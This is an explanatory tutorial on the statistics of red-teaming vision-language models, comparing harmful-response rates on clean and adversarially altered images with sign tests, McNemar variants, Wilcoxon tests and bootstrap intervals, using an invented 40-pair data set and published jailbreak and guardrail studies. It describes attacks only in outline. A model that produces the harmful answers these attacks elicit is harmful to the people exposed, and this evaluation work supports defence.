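# Comparing attack conditions with a clean baseline on few prompt-image pairs: sign tests, bootstrap intervals and their limits

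## What is being compared, and why run both conditions on the same pairs?

A vision-language model takes text and images as input and answers in text, so it can, for example, summarize a scanned contract. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, and safety researchers test whether the refusals hold. In much of this testing, an attacker alters the image so that the model gives an answer it would otherwise have withheld. The researchers want to know how much more often the model gives harmful answers with the altered image than with the original.

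We can't settle that from the attacked runs alone, because some models give harmful answers to some requests whatever image comes with them. So evaluators run each request twice, once with its unaltered image (the *clean baseline*) and once with the altered image (the *attack condition*). The unit of the study is the *prompt-image pair*, a text prompt and an image given to the model together as one test item. The word "paired" in "paired comparison" refers instead to matching the two runs of the same item.

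### From answers to numbers

A *judge*, either a person or another model, labels each answer harmful or not. The *harmful-response rate* is the share of items whose answer is labeled harmful. *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way for a benchmark of 50,430 meme-based items, with a moderation model as the judge. Other judges give a graded score. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) combines manual yes-or-no assessment with toxicity scores, and counts a response when its score exceeds 0.5, which makes the graded outcome binary.

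Both conditions need the same judge with the same instructions. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of public AI evaluation bodies, recommends identical scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for all outputs being compared. The guide doesn't cover adversarial testing, but its advice applies here too, because a judge who is stricter about the attacked answers will produce a difference even if the attack does nothing.

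Judging by published figures, the clean baseline matters quite a lot in practice. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) tested MiniGPT-4 on 40 harmful instructions in four categories. With a benign image, the model complied at rates between 20.0% and 50.1%, depending on the category. The benchmark of Lee and colleagues instead uses the instruction with no image as its baseline, and the results vary widely between models. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 31.07% of the harmful instructions as text alone and to 75.41% with the meme attached. For the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the figures were 1.91% and 8.80%. Anyone who saw only LLaVA's 75.41% would attribute to the meme many failures that also occur with the text alone.

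Evaluators therefore measure the effect of an attack as a difference on each item. Let $A_i$ be the outcome of item $i$ under attack and $B_i$ its outcome when clean, with 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. The within-item difference $d_i = A_i - B_i$ is 1 if only the attacked run was harmful, −1 if only the clean run was harmful, and 0 if the two agree. *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary* (2026), a study of multimodal models, uses the same form for its accuracy comparisons and reports the mean difference in percentage points. For graded scores, the difference is likewise the attacked score minus the clean score.

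### Forty pairs

The running example is an invented data set of 40 prompt-image pairs. That size is realistic, since *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* still used the 40 instructions from 2023 as a test set this year. Each invented pair falls into one of four cells.

| | Safe under attack | Harmful under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe when clean** | 23 | 9 | 32 |
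| **Harmful when clean** | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **Total** | 25 | 15 | 40 |

The clean harmful-response rate is 8 out of 40, or 20%. Under attack it is 15 out of 40, or 37.5%, a rise of 17.5 percentage points. Averaging the item-by-item differences gives the same number, since nine differences of +1 and two of −1 sum to 7, and 7/40 is 17.5%. The 11 items whose outcome differs between the conditions are the *discordant pairs*. Two of them went from harmful to safe under attack. This can happen without an error in the data, because a changed picture may trigger a refusal, and a model that samples its answers at random will sometimes respond differently to the same input.

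Even in a table this small, "attack success rate" could mean several things. Many papers use the phrase for the raw harmful-response rate under attack, here 37.5%. Others use it for something closer to the rise over the baseline, here 17.5 points. It could also mean the share of initially safe items that turned harmful, here 9 out of 32, or about 28%. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* showed four models medical images with a cancer lesion and recorded how often each model missed it. The miss rates ran from 17% to 41% on unaltered inputs and from 57% to 92% under attack. Its attack success rates are 33%, 40%, 67% and 51%, which match the rise in each model's miss rate to within two points. A reader who compared those numbers with raw rates from another paper could rank the attacks wrongly.

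### What pairing does to the error

The mean of the within-item differences always equals the difference between the two overall rates, so keeping track of individual items changes only the uncertainty around the estimate.

If the evaluators repeated the study with 40 new pairs of the same sort, they would get a somewhat different rise, perhaps 12 points or 25. The *standard error* is the typical size of this variation between studies. Some of it arises because some requests are more likely than others to elicit the behaviour being measured, and a study may by chance contain many of them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses exams as a comparison. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may simply have been easier. If both sat the same exam, its difficulty couldn't explain the gap, so the same 10 points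 would be stronger evidence that the second candidate is better.

The algebra is short. Let $a$ be the distance of an item's attack outcome from the attack average, and $b$ the distance of its clean outcome from the clean average. The item's difference then lies $a - b$ away from the average difference. The square of that is $a^2 + b^2 - 2ab$, and averaging over items gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

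Dividing this variance by the number of items and taking the square root gives the standard error of the mean difference. The covariance, which is the average of $ab$, is positive when items that go badly in one condition tend to go badly in the other. The formula subtracts it twice. An analyst who treats the two sets of runs as unrelated leaves out the covariance term.

For a yes-or-no outcome with rate $p$ the variance is $p(1-p)$. In the example that gives $0.375 \times 0.625 = 0.234$ under attack and $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.160$ when clean, which sum to 0.394. Dividing by 40 and taking the root yields a standard error of 9.9 points. This is the figure for someone who ignores the pairing. The covariance is the share of items harmful in both conditions minus the product of the two rates, so $0.15 - 0.375 \times 0.2 = 0.075$. Subtracting it twice leaves 0.244, and the standard error drops to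 7.8 points. (Some authors divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when they estimate the variance. That makes it 7.9.)

If the two conditions used different items, the evaluators would need about 65 items in each, or 130 model runs instead of 80, to get the same precision of 7.8 points. When the outcomes have equal variance in both conditions, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation between the outcomes. Here the variances differ slightly, so a correlation of 0.39 reduces the variance by 38%.

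Pairing removes only the variation that comes from shared difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits each score into the item's underlying average, meaning the model's mean score over endless repeated attempts, and a random part specific to the particular answer. The random parts of two separate runs are independent, so the covariance between the runs comes entirely from the underlying averages. If a model's answers are close to a coin flip on every item, there is little shared difficulty to remove, so pairing helps little.

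How much pairing helps depends on more than the two rates. All four rows below have 8 harmful answers in the clean condition and 15 under attack, a rise of 17.5 points.

| Harmful in both | Harmful only under attack | Harmful only when clean | Safe in both | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 0 | 25 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 9 | 2 | 23 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | 9.9 |
| 0 | 15 | 8 | 17 | 11.7 |

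With 3 items harmful in both conditions, the overlap is exactly what we would expect if the two sets of outcomes were unrelated (20% of 37.5% of 40), and the paired standard error equals the unpaired one. With no overlap, the correlation is negative and pairing makes the comparison noisier. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) also mention this possibility in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. It would take an unusual attack, one that makes the model safe on every item where it was harmful before and harmful on others. Even then, the unpaired standard error of 9.9 points would be wrong, because both runs used the same items.

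More commonly, pairing fails to improve precision because the model is very safe. If no item draws a harmful answer in the clean condition, the covariance is zero whatever happens under attack. Qwen2.5-VL-32B is close to this, with a text-only rate of 1.91%. Pairing doesn't hurt in this case either. Evaluators write 40 prompts instead of 80, though they also learn about fewer prompts.

Evidence from real evaluations suggests that pairing helps about as much as it does in the example. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the standard error of the difference between two typical models at about 6 points unpaired and 4 points paired. Wang also reports a rule of thumb from a very large number of model comparisons: the variance of the paired difference is close to the variance of a single model's score. The invented table fits this rule, with a variance of 0.244 for the paired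 difference and 0.234 for the attack condition. But Wang's data all concern correct and incorrect answers from different models, so it is unclear whether the rule holds for one model under two versions of an image. One might expect one model's answers to the two versions to agree more often than two different models' answers do, but a strong attack works by reducing that agreement.

A paired comparison requires item-level results. In *evalci*, a software library for such comparisons, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a published table of nine language models but had to use unpaired tests, because the source gave only each model's overall accuracy. Readers of a safety paper that reports only "20% clean, 37.5% attacked" can't run a paired test either, and the standard error of the difference could be anywhere from 6.0 to 11.7 points. Reporting the four counts of the two-by-two table would be enough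 to solve both problems.

### Miller's recommendation and its small print

Paired analysis is a long-established statistical method. Its current standing in language-model evaluation owes much to Miller, who recommended comparing two models by their question-level paired differences instead of their two summary scores. Questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for another, so pairing improves precision, a gain Miller calls "free". Miller also asks authors to report the difference, its standard error and the correlation between the scores. The paper's worked example understates the gain. For two sets of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5, Miller states that pairing reduces the variance from 1/6 to 1/9. Miller's own formula gives 1/12, a reduction of one half instead of one third.

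Other papers have adopted this advice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Miller and Wang on the greater power of paired analysis and bases its own design on paired comparisons. In vision-language research, *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) compares defences against attacks using paired tests on binary outcomes, because every configuration was tested on the same examples.

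The *null hypothesis* is the assumption being tested, here that the attack makes no difference on average. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It also doesn't measure the size of the effect, since a trivial effect can have a tiny p-value in a large enough study.

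A 95% *confidence interval* is a range computed by a method that, if sound, captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The 95% describes the method, since any single interval either contains the true value or misses it. Miller computes the interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the same 40 pairs, this gives a rise of between 2.2 and 32.8 points with the paired standard error, and between −2.0 and 37.0 points, which includes zero, with the unpaired one.

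That is not enough to conclude that the attack works. The factor 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Here there are only forty results, and most are zeros. Wang invokes the theorem for samples of more than about 100, and Bowyer and colleagues argue that intervals of this kind are usually too narrow below a few hundred items. Neither objection applies to the pairing itself. Miller also adds a correction for related groups of questions, which the simple formula omits.

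### Three questions to keep apart

From a two-by-two table, an evaluator can test whether the attack changed anything at all and estimate how much it changed. The test gives a p-value, and the estimate comes with an interval. A test that finds no clear change doesn't rule out a large one, because results from 40 pairs may be consistent with both no effect and a rise of 30 points.

The arithmetic helps least in deciding which prompts, images and attacks the answer holds for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for the wider population are larger because they must also allow for chance in which questions were included, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the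 wider population. The standard errors above are for the wider population. They treat the 40 pairs as a random draw from a large pool of similar pairs, an assumption Miller makes openly by referring to a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" pool of questions.

The assumption is strong for attack studies. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* uses 40 hand-picked instructions, so it is unclear exactly which pool they represent. The images raise a similar problem. Lee and colleagues object that safety tests rely on synthetic or heavily manipulated images that ordinary users rarely encounter, and that the results may not carry over to everyday use. Even with 40 prompts, a study that tests only one attack has a sample size of one for attacks.

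## How does a sign test decide whether the attack changed anything?

In 29 of the 40 invented pairs, the two answers got the same label. A *sign test* ignores these ties. In the 11 discordant pairs, the answer became harmful under attack 9 times and safe twice, and the test compares that split with what a fair coin would produce.

The sign test can ignore the 29 of 40 pairs with the same outcome in both conditions because they don't affect the difference between the two rates. Items harmful in both conditions add the same amount to each rate, and items safe in both add nothing. The two rates are therefore equal exactly when an item is as likely to turn harmful under attack as to turn safe. If the attack makes no difference on average, each discordant pair is like a fair coin toss.

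### Eleven tosses

Let $b$ be the number of items harmful only under attack and $c$ the number harmful only when clean. Items with the same outcome in both conditions are zeros and count on neither side, as McGill University's course notes *The sign test* explain, so the test uses $n = b + c$ items. Under the null hypothesis, the count on either side follows a binomial distribution with probability one half, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a fair coin.

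Eleven tosses can come out in $2^{11} = 2048$ equally likely sequences. One of these has no tails, 11 have one tail and 55 have two, so 67 sequences have two tails or fewer. A split of 2 to 9 would have been just as surprising as 9 to 2, so the evaluator doubles the count to 134. The p-value is 134/2048, or 0.065. In general,

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^{n}},$$

and $p$ is 1 when $b = c$.

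A p-value of 0.065 is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The paired bell-curve interval for the same data excluded zero, so an evaluator who relied on it would have reported an effect. The sign test doesn't assume a bell curve and is valid for any number of pairs. But it requires the pairs to be independent, which is doubtful when several share an image.

The sign test can also miss an attack that changes many answers, because it only detects whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other. Suppose an attack on 40 items turns ten safe answers harmful and ten harmful answers safe. The split is 10 to 10 and the p-value is 1, although half of the answers changed. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a single discordant pair proves that the altered image changed the answer on that item, but it doesn't show that the attack makes harmful answers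 more common.

Dixon and Mood (1946), in *The Statistical Sign Test*, presented the method as a simple way to compare two columns of paired observations using only the signs of the differences. They included a table of how many disagreeing signs are compatible with each significance level, for up to 100 pairs. McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, gave two formulas for judging the difference between two percentages measured on the same subjects. The test for paired yes-or-no outcomes is now named after him. Its exact version is the sign test applied to differences of +1, 0 and −1, so an "exact McNemar test" is the calculation above.

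### How lopsided the split must be

The next table gives the least lopsided split with a p-value below 0.05 for each of several numbers of discordant pairs. The last two columns show what happens if one pair changes sides.

| Discordant pairs | Least lopsided significant split | p-value | One pair fewer on the larger side | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6–0 | 0.031 | 5–1 | 0.219 |
| 7 | 7–0 | 0.016 | 6–1 | 0.125 |
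| 8 | 8–0 | 0.008 | 7–1 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 8–1 | 0.039 | 7–2 | 0.180 |
| 10 | 9–1 | 0.021 | 8–2 | 0.109 |
| 11 | 10–1 | 0.012 | 9–2 | 0.065 |
| 12 | 10–2 | 0.039 | 9–3 | 0.146 |
| 15 | 12–3 | 0.035 | 11–4 | 0.118 |
| 20 | 15–5 | 0.041 | 14–6 | 0.115 |
| 30 | 21–9 | 0.043 | 20–10 | 0.099 |

With only five discordant pairs, a two-sided sign test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level. Even if all five go the same way, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. A study of 40 pairs in which the attack changes only five answers therefore cannot produce a significant result.

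The table has no column for the total number of pairs because the sign test doesn't use it. Suppose an attack turns six safe answers harmful and no harmful answers safe. The harmful-response rate rises by 15 percentage points if there are 40 pairs, but by only 0.6 points if there are 1,000. The p-value is 0.031 in both cases because it reflects how consistently the answers change in one direction, not how large the effect is.

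### Exact or mid-p?

The p-values in the table change in large steps. With 11 discordant pairs, a split of 10 to 1 gives 0.012 and a split of 9 to 2 gives 0.065, with no possible value in between. An evaluator who declares an effect below 0.05 will therefore do so only at 10 to 1 or 11 to 0. A fair coin produces splits that uneven, in either direction, 24 times in 2,048, or 1.2% of the time, so the risk of a false alarm is much smaller than the 5% the evaluator accepted. Statisticians call such a test *conservative*, and it misses more real effects than a test that used the full 5%.

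The *mid-p* version softens the jumps by giving half weight to the observed split. In the example, 55 of the 2,048 sequences have exactly two tails. Halving that count on both sides lowers the doubled total from 134 to 79. The p-value is then 79/2048, or 0.039, so the same nine-to-two split is now significant.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, make the strongest case for this version. Their opening example is a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant, in which seven children changed in one direction and one in the other. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. They then calculated how often each version gives a false positive at a nominal 5% level in 9,595 scenarios with between 10 and 100 pairs. The scenarios with 35 to 60 pairs are closest in size to the invented data set.

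| Version of McNemar's test | p-value for 9–2 | Average false-alarm rate, 35–60 pairs | Highest false-alarm rate, 35–60 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.065 | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Mid-p | 0.039 | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Bell-curve approximation | 0.035 | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| Approximation with continuity correction | 0.070 | 2.0% | 3.1% |

The approximation in the third row divides $b - c$ by $\sqrt{b + c}$, which gives $7/\sqrt{11} = 2.11$ here, and compares the result with a standard normal curve. The continuity correction subtracts 1 from the size of the difference before dividing, which brings the result close to the exact test. All four calculations are called McNemar's test, so a paper should state which one it used.

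The mid-p version's false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in any of the 9,595 scenarios. Fagerland and colleagues conclude that nobody should ever use the exact version. An exact test that also uses the tied pairs performed slightly better than mid-p but is much harder to compute. They warn that their scenarios give outcome rates near 0% and 100% more weight than real studies would, which makes the average false-alarm rates look lower than usual. That weighting may be about right for tests of well-defended models, where harmful answers are rare.

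The exact test is proven to keep its false-positive rate at or below 5%, whereas the mid-p test has only been found to do so in a large set of calculations. In the table of splits, which covers up to 20 discordant pairs, the two tests disagree about significance only when the total is 5, 8, 11, 14, 16 or 19. At those totals the mid-p test does exceed 5%. With 11 discordant pairs, for example, it declares an effect at 9 to 2, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven 6.5% of the time. Its overall rate stays below 5% because the number of discordant pairs varies between studies and most totals have a rate well under the limit. That is acceptable to someone who cares about the error rate over many studies, but someone who must defend this one result, with its 11 discordant pairs, has some reason to prefer the exact test.

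Recent advice mostly favours mid-p. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of reporting for clinical AI models, describes it as often preferred in small to moderate samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a software package for AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items, which uses mid-p by default for paired yes-or-no outcomes. In Arawjo's simulations, the exact test raised false alarms 1.0% of the time and detected real differences 28.4% of the time, compared with 1.9% and 33.2% for mid-p. In each test's worst setting, the false-alarm rate was 7.7% for mid-p and 5.3% for the exact test. The exact test's long-run rate cannot exceed 5%, so some of the excess must be noise from having only 300 simulated studies per setting.

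Mid-p seems a sensible default for a few dozen pairs, as long as the evaluators commit to it before they see the data. Choosing afterwards would let them decide whether a 9 to 2 split counts as significant. Both versions need only the counts $b$ and $c$, so readers can calculate either one if a paper reports those counts.

### One direction or two

The doubling in the calculation makes the test *two-sided*, so it counts surprising results in both directions. A *one-sided* test counts only those in the direction the evaluator has named, here more harm under attack. Its p-value for the example is 67/2048, or 0.033, which is significant even without mid-p. Five out of five changes towards more harm would also be significant, with a p-value of 1/32.

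A one-sided test can be reasonable because an attacker wants harmful answers, and a safety team may care only whether the attack produces more of them. However, the test can't provide evidence that harm decreased. If harm had increased on 2 pairs and decreased on 9, the p-value would have been 0.994, and the evaluators could have reported only that they found no increase. They might then miss an important effect, such as the altered images triggering refusals.

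The evaluator must choose the direction of a one-sided test before seeing the data. With 11 discordant pairs, a one-sided test at the 5% level is significant if the split is 9 to 2 or more extreme in the chosen direction, which a fair coin produces 3.3% of the time. An evaluator who looks at the data and then picks whichever direction is ahead will also declare an effect at 2 to 9, which doubles the false-alarm rate to 6.5%. Without a dated plan, readers can't tell when the evaluator chose the direction, so the two-sided test is safer to publish.

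### When the judge gives a score

A judge who rates harm on a scale provides more information than a yes or no, but a sign test discards much of it because it counts a rise of one point and a rise of ten as the same plus sign. There are two common alternatives.

The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* ranks the non-zero differences by size, ignoring their signs, so that the smallest gets rank 1. It then adds up the ranks of the negative differences. If the attack does nothing, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. The p-value therefore comes from the share of all possible sign assignments that give a rank sum at least as extreme as the observed one. The *sign-flip permutation test* does the same with the differences themselves instead of their ranks. With many items there are too many assignments to list, so software draws a large random sample of them.

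The three tests can give very different results. For example, two more invented studies have 20 items each, with harm scored from 0 to 10. In both studies, the model refused most items under both conditions, and the difference in harm score for those items is zero.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Items with no difference | 11 | 12 |
| Increases under attack | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
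| Decreases under attack | 1, 2, 3 | 10 |
| Mean difference over 20 items | +1.95 | +0.90 |
| Sign test, exact p-value | 0.51 | 0.070 |
| Wilcoxon, exact p-value | 0.055 | 0.195 |
| Sign-flip, exact p-value | 0.043 | 0.297 |

In study A there are nine non-zero differences, so there are 512 ways to assign the signs. For the signed-rank test, the decreases have ranks 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. Only 14 assignments give a sum of 6 or less, and doubling this gives a two-sided p-value of 28/512, or 0.055. For the sign-flip test, the decreases also add up to 6 points, but only 11 assignments give that total or less, because the smallest increase is 5 points but has rank 4. The sign test uses only the count of six increases and three decreases, a split that would not be unusual in nine tosses of a fair coin. It gives three small decreases the same weight as three large increases, even if the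 decreases are only noise in the judge's scoring.

In Study B, the order of the three tests is reversed. Seven items got somewhat worse under attack, and one went from the most harmful score to a refusal. The sign test counts that item as one of eight equal signs. The sign-flip test weights it by its full ten-point change, which almost cancels the effect of the other seven. Wilcoxon falls in between because it weights items by rank, and the highest rank is 8.

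The choice of test depends on what the scores mean, not on which pattern appears. A sign test requires only that a judge can tell which of two answers is more harmful. Wilcoxon also requires that the sizes of the differences can be compared, so that going from 0 to 3 is a smaller step than going from 4 to 8. The sign-flip test requires the points themselves to be meaningful, because an increase of 10 cancels ten decreases of 1. Harm rubrics rarely justify that much confidence in the scale.

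The tests also differ in what they assume under the null hypothesis. If the attack has no effect, the labels "attack" and "clean" are arbitrary, every difference could equally have had the other sign, and all three tests are valid. If the null hypothesis is weaker, for example that the typical difference is zero, the sign test is still valid, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sign test* describes its use for testing a median. The other two need the differences to be symmetric around zero, with large increases as common as large decreases. An attack that usually does nothing or slightly lowers the score, but occasionally breaks the model completely, would violate this.

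Zeros need particular care when the model refuses most requests in both conditions. The sign test drops them, and they don't affect the sign-flip test because flipping the sign of a zero leaves it unchanged. The usual Wilcoxon procedure drops zeros before ranking, but a variant by the statistician John Pratt ranks them first, as the smallest differences, and then drops them. In study A, Pratt's variant would give the nine remaining differences ranks 12 to 20 instead of 1 to 9. The smallest difference would then have more than half the weight of the largest, so the test would behave more like a sign test, and its p-value would rise from 0.055 to 0.18. The choice between these procedures is often a single setting in the software, and a paper should state which one it used.

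Ignoring magnitudes makes the sign test less likely to detect real differences. Dixon (1953), in *Power Functions of the Sign Test and Power Efficiency for Normal Alternatives*, compared it with the t-test, the standard test for a mean, on bell-shaped data and found that its relative efficiency fell as samples and effects got larger. Arawjo simulated scores closer to those of AI evaluations, including some with many zeros. For scores on a continuous scale, the sign test detected 43.9% of real differences, Wilcoxon 53.7% and the permutation test 54.1%. On a five-point scale, the figures were 40.8%, 47.2% and 43.2%. The permutation test probably does worse there because whole-number scores allow only a limited set of totals, which produces jumps like those of the exact sign test.

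Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon test for numeric scores, partly because it makes no parametric assumptions, and offers the sign test as the conservative option. The Wilcoxon test still assumes symmetry, unless the null hypothesis is no effect at all.

The choice of test matters little for yes-or-no outcomes. Every non-zero difference has size 1, so the sign test and the sign-flip test become the same calculation as exact McNemar, and their results in the evalstats simulations are identical to the last digit. Wilcoxon was slightly more powerful than mid-p on such data, which Arawjo calls odd. This is probably because most software switches Wilcoxon to a bell-curve approximation when differences tie in size. If all of them tie, the formula reduces to $(b - c)/\sqrt{b + c}$, which is McNemar's approximation. Fagerland and colleagues had already found that this version is slightly more powerful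 than mid-p but produces slightly too many false alarms. Arawjo chose mid-p anyway, partly because Wilcoxon disagreed with the confidence interval that evalstats prints beside it about three times as often as mid-p did.

### The exact test in a guardrail study

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, used the exact test to study guardrails, the filters and checks that developers add to a model to stop harmful answers. One set of comparisons tested a defence that rechecks the model's answer only when the input includes an image. For each comparison, the researchers ran 100 harmful prompts, once as text alone and once with an unrelated image attached, and applied a two-sided exact McNemar test to the discordant pairs. The comparisons covered five models and two ways of disguising the requests.

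In nine of the ten comparisons, harmful answers became much rarer with the image attached, with p-values of at most 0.00001. For GPT-4o-mini and one kind of disguise, the harmful-response rate fell from 54% to 1%, with a p-value of $3 \times 10^{-15}$. The results table omits the discordant counts, but with 100 prompts, only a split of 54 to 1 fits both the two rates and the p-value.

Two other comparisons also show that p-values rank effects poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 52% to 28%, a drop of 24 points, with a p-value of 0.000003. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 42% to 17%, a drop of 25 points, but its p-value of 0.00001 is more than three times as high. The recovered splits are 26 to 2 for Claude and 29 to 4 for Gemini, so Gemini's changes were less consistent.

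The tenth comparison had no harmful answers in either condition, because the model vendor's content filter had already stopped nearly everything. With no discordant pairs, the sign test has nothing to count. Its exact p-value is 1 by convention, and McNemar's approximation is undefined because it divides zero by zero. Zhang and colleagues marked the result as not significant because of saturation and excluded it from their analysis. That is the right decision for a study of a defence, since a rate of zero can't fall.

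An attack study with no harmful answers in either condition would be different, because the rate could have risen but didn't. A confidence interval for the rate of harmful answers under attack would then be useful. Zhang and colleagues report Wilson intervals for every rate. These remain reliable near 0% and 100%, where intervals based on the bell curve do not. For 0 harmful answers out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

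In the same study, the defence does nothing without an image, so the text-only runs with and without it are repeats of the same experiment. Labels still flipped between the two runs on up to 28 of the 100 prompts. In the comparison with 28 flips, the overall rate moved by only 2 points, so the flips split 15 to 13, which is consistent with a fair coin. Another of the ten repeats had 8 flips and a shift of 6 points, so the split was 7 to 1. The exact test gives 0.070 for that split and mid-p gives 0.039, which is a false alarm because nothing had changed. One false alarm among ten such comparisons is not surprising at a 5% risk, and it doesn't discredit mid-p.

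Even a very small p-value doesn't show that the evaluators ran the right comparison. The smallest in the set, $4 \times 10^{-18}$, was for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose harmful-response rate fell from 68% to 5%. In those runs, the researchers had given the defence's internal checks the plain request behind the disguise, which a real defender would never see. When they gave the checks only what an attacker would send, the drop shrank from 63 points to 3 and was no longer significant.

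## How large is the effect, and can a bootstrap interval be trusted?

A p-value of 0.065 doesn't measure how much harm the attack adds. The harmful-response rate rose by 17.5 percentage points in the 40 invented pairs, but a safety team deciding whether to delay a release would want to know whether the true rise could be as small as 2 points or as large as 30. A confidence interval estimates that range, and many evaluators compute one by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing new samples from the data they already have.

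### Resampling whole pairs

Evaluators can rarely afford to repeat a study with fresh pairs. The bootstrap uses the 40 observed pairs as a stand-in for the pool they came from. The simplest version, the *percentile bootstrap*, has four steps:

1. Draw 40 pairs at random from the 40 observed ones, with replacement. Some pairs will appear twice or more, and about 36% won't appear at all. Each drawn pair keeps both of its outcomes, clean and attacked.
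2. Compute the mean within-item difference for this resample.
3. Repeat the first two steps 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 means. The 250th and the 9,750th, which are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, are the limits of the 95% interval.

In the running example, the interval is 2.5 to 32.5 points. Both limits are multiples of 2.5 because one item out of 40 equals 2.5 points. The interval excludes zero because only about 1.7% of the resamples show no change or a fall, which is less than the 2.5% the method cuts off at the bottom.

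More resamples make the interval's limits less noisy, but they add no information about the model. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples in their simulations because the method's performance depends heavily on the number of resamples.

A common programming mistake is to resample the clean results and the attacked results separately. Each resample then combines the clean outcomes of one set of items with the attacked outcomes of another, which destroys the pairing. The two rates are still right on average, so the mistake is easy to overlook. But the interval widens, running from −2.5 to 37.5 points, and now includes zero. If outcomes in the two conditions were negatively correlated, the same mistake would make the interval too narrow.

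One of several refinements, the *bias-corrected and accelerated* (BCa) bootstrap, uses the same resamples but takes its limits from different percentiles. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes its two adjustments. One depends on the share of resamples that fall below the observed value, and the other on how skewed the data are. The first is awkward with yes-or-no outcomes because many resamples tie with the observed value, about one in eight in the running example. If the software counts only resamples strictly below the observed 17.5 points, BCa gives an interval of 0 to 30 points. If it also counts half of the ties, the interval is 2.5 to 32.5 points.

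The *studentised* bootstrap divides the distance between each resample's mean and the observed mean by that resample's standard error. The percentiles of these ratios then replace the usual ±1.96. A resample with no changes has a standard error of zero, which leaves the ratio undefined. The *smoothed* bootstrap adds a little random noise to every drawn value to fill the gaps between possible results, which makes more sense for scores than for yes-or-no outcomes.

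### Intervals that add imaginary results

Other methods skip the resampling and correct the bell-curve formula directly. The best known is the *Wilson interval* for a single rate. The ordinary formula computes the standard error from the observed rate, which goes badly wrong when that rate is 0% or 100%, since the standard error is then zero. The Wilson interval instead collects every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, using the standard error that the possible true rate itself implies. For an observed rate $\hat p$ among $N$ items, with $z = 1.96$, solving the resulting quadratic gives

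$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2N}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\frac{z^2}{4N^2}}.$$

Anglin explains that the Wilson interval is centred on the rate we would get after adding about four imaginary observations, half of them successes and half failures, rather than on the observed rate. In the running example, the interval is 10.5% to 34.8% for the clean rate of 20%, and 24.2% to 53.0% for the attacked rate of 37.5%. A model with no harmful answers in 40 runs would have an interval of 0% to 8.8%.

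Comparing the two conditions requires an interval for the difference between them, because each of the two intervals here is calculated from one condition alone, without using the pairing. Their overlap is therefore not good evidence that the attack had no effect.

Bonett and Price's interval applies the same trick to paired differences. It adds one imaginary pair that turned harmful under attack and one that turned safe, and then uses the ordinary paired formula. With $b$ pairs harmful only under attack, $c$ harmful only when clean, and $N$ pairs in total, the interval is

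$$\frac{b-c}{N+2} \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{N+2}\left[\frac{b+c+2}{N+2}-\left(\frac{b-c}{N+2}\right)^2\right]}.$$

In the example, the split of 9 to 2 becomes 10 to 3 among 42 pairs. The centre moves from 17.5 to 16.7, and the interval runs from 0.6 to 32.7 points.

### Why the intervals exclude zero when the exact test doesn't

| Method | Result for the 40 pairs |
|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 2.5 to 32.5 points |
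| Bell-curve approximation | 2.2 to 32.8 points |
| Bonett-Price | 0.6 to 32.7 points |
| Exact sign test | p = 0.065 |
| Mid-p sign test | p = 0.039 |

All three intervals lie above zero, although the exact test isn't significant. These results don't contradict each other, because they answer slightly different questions about the same 11 discordant pairs.

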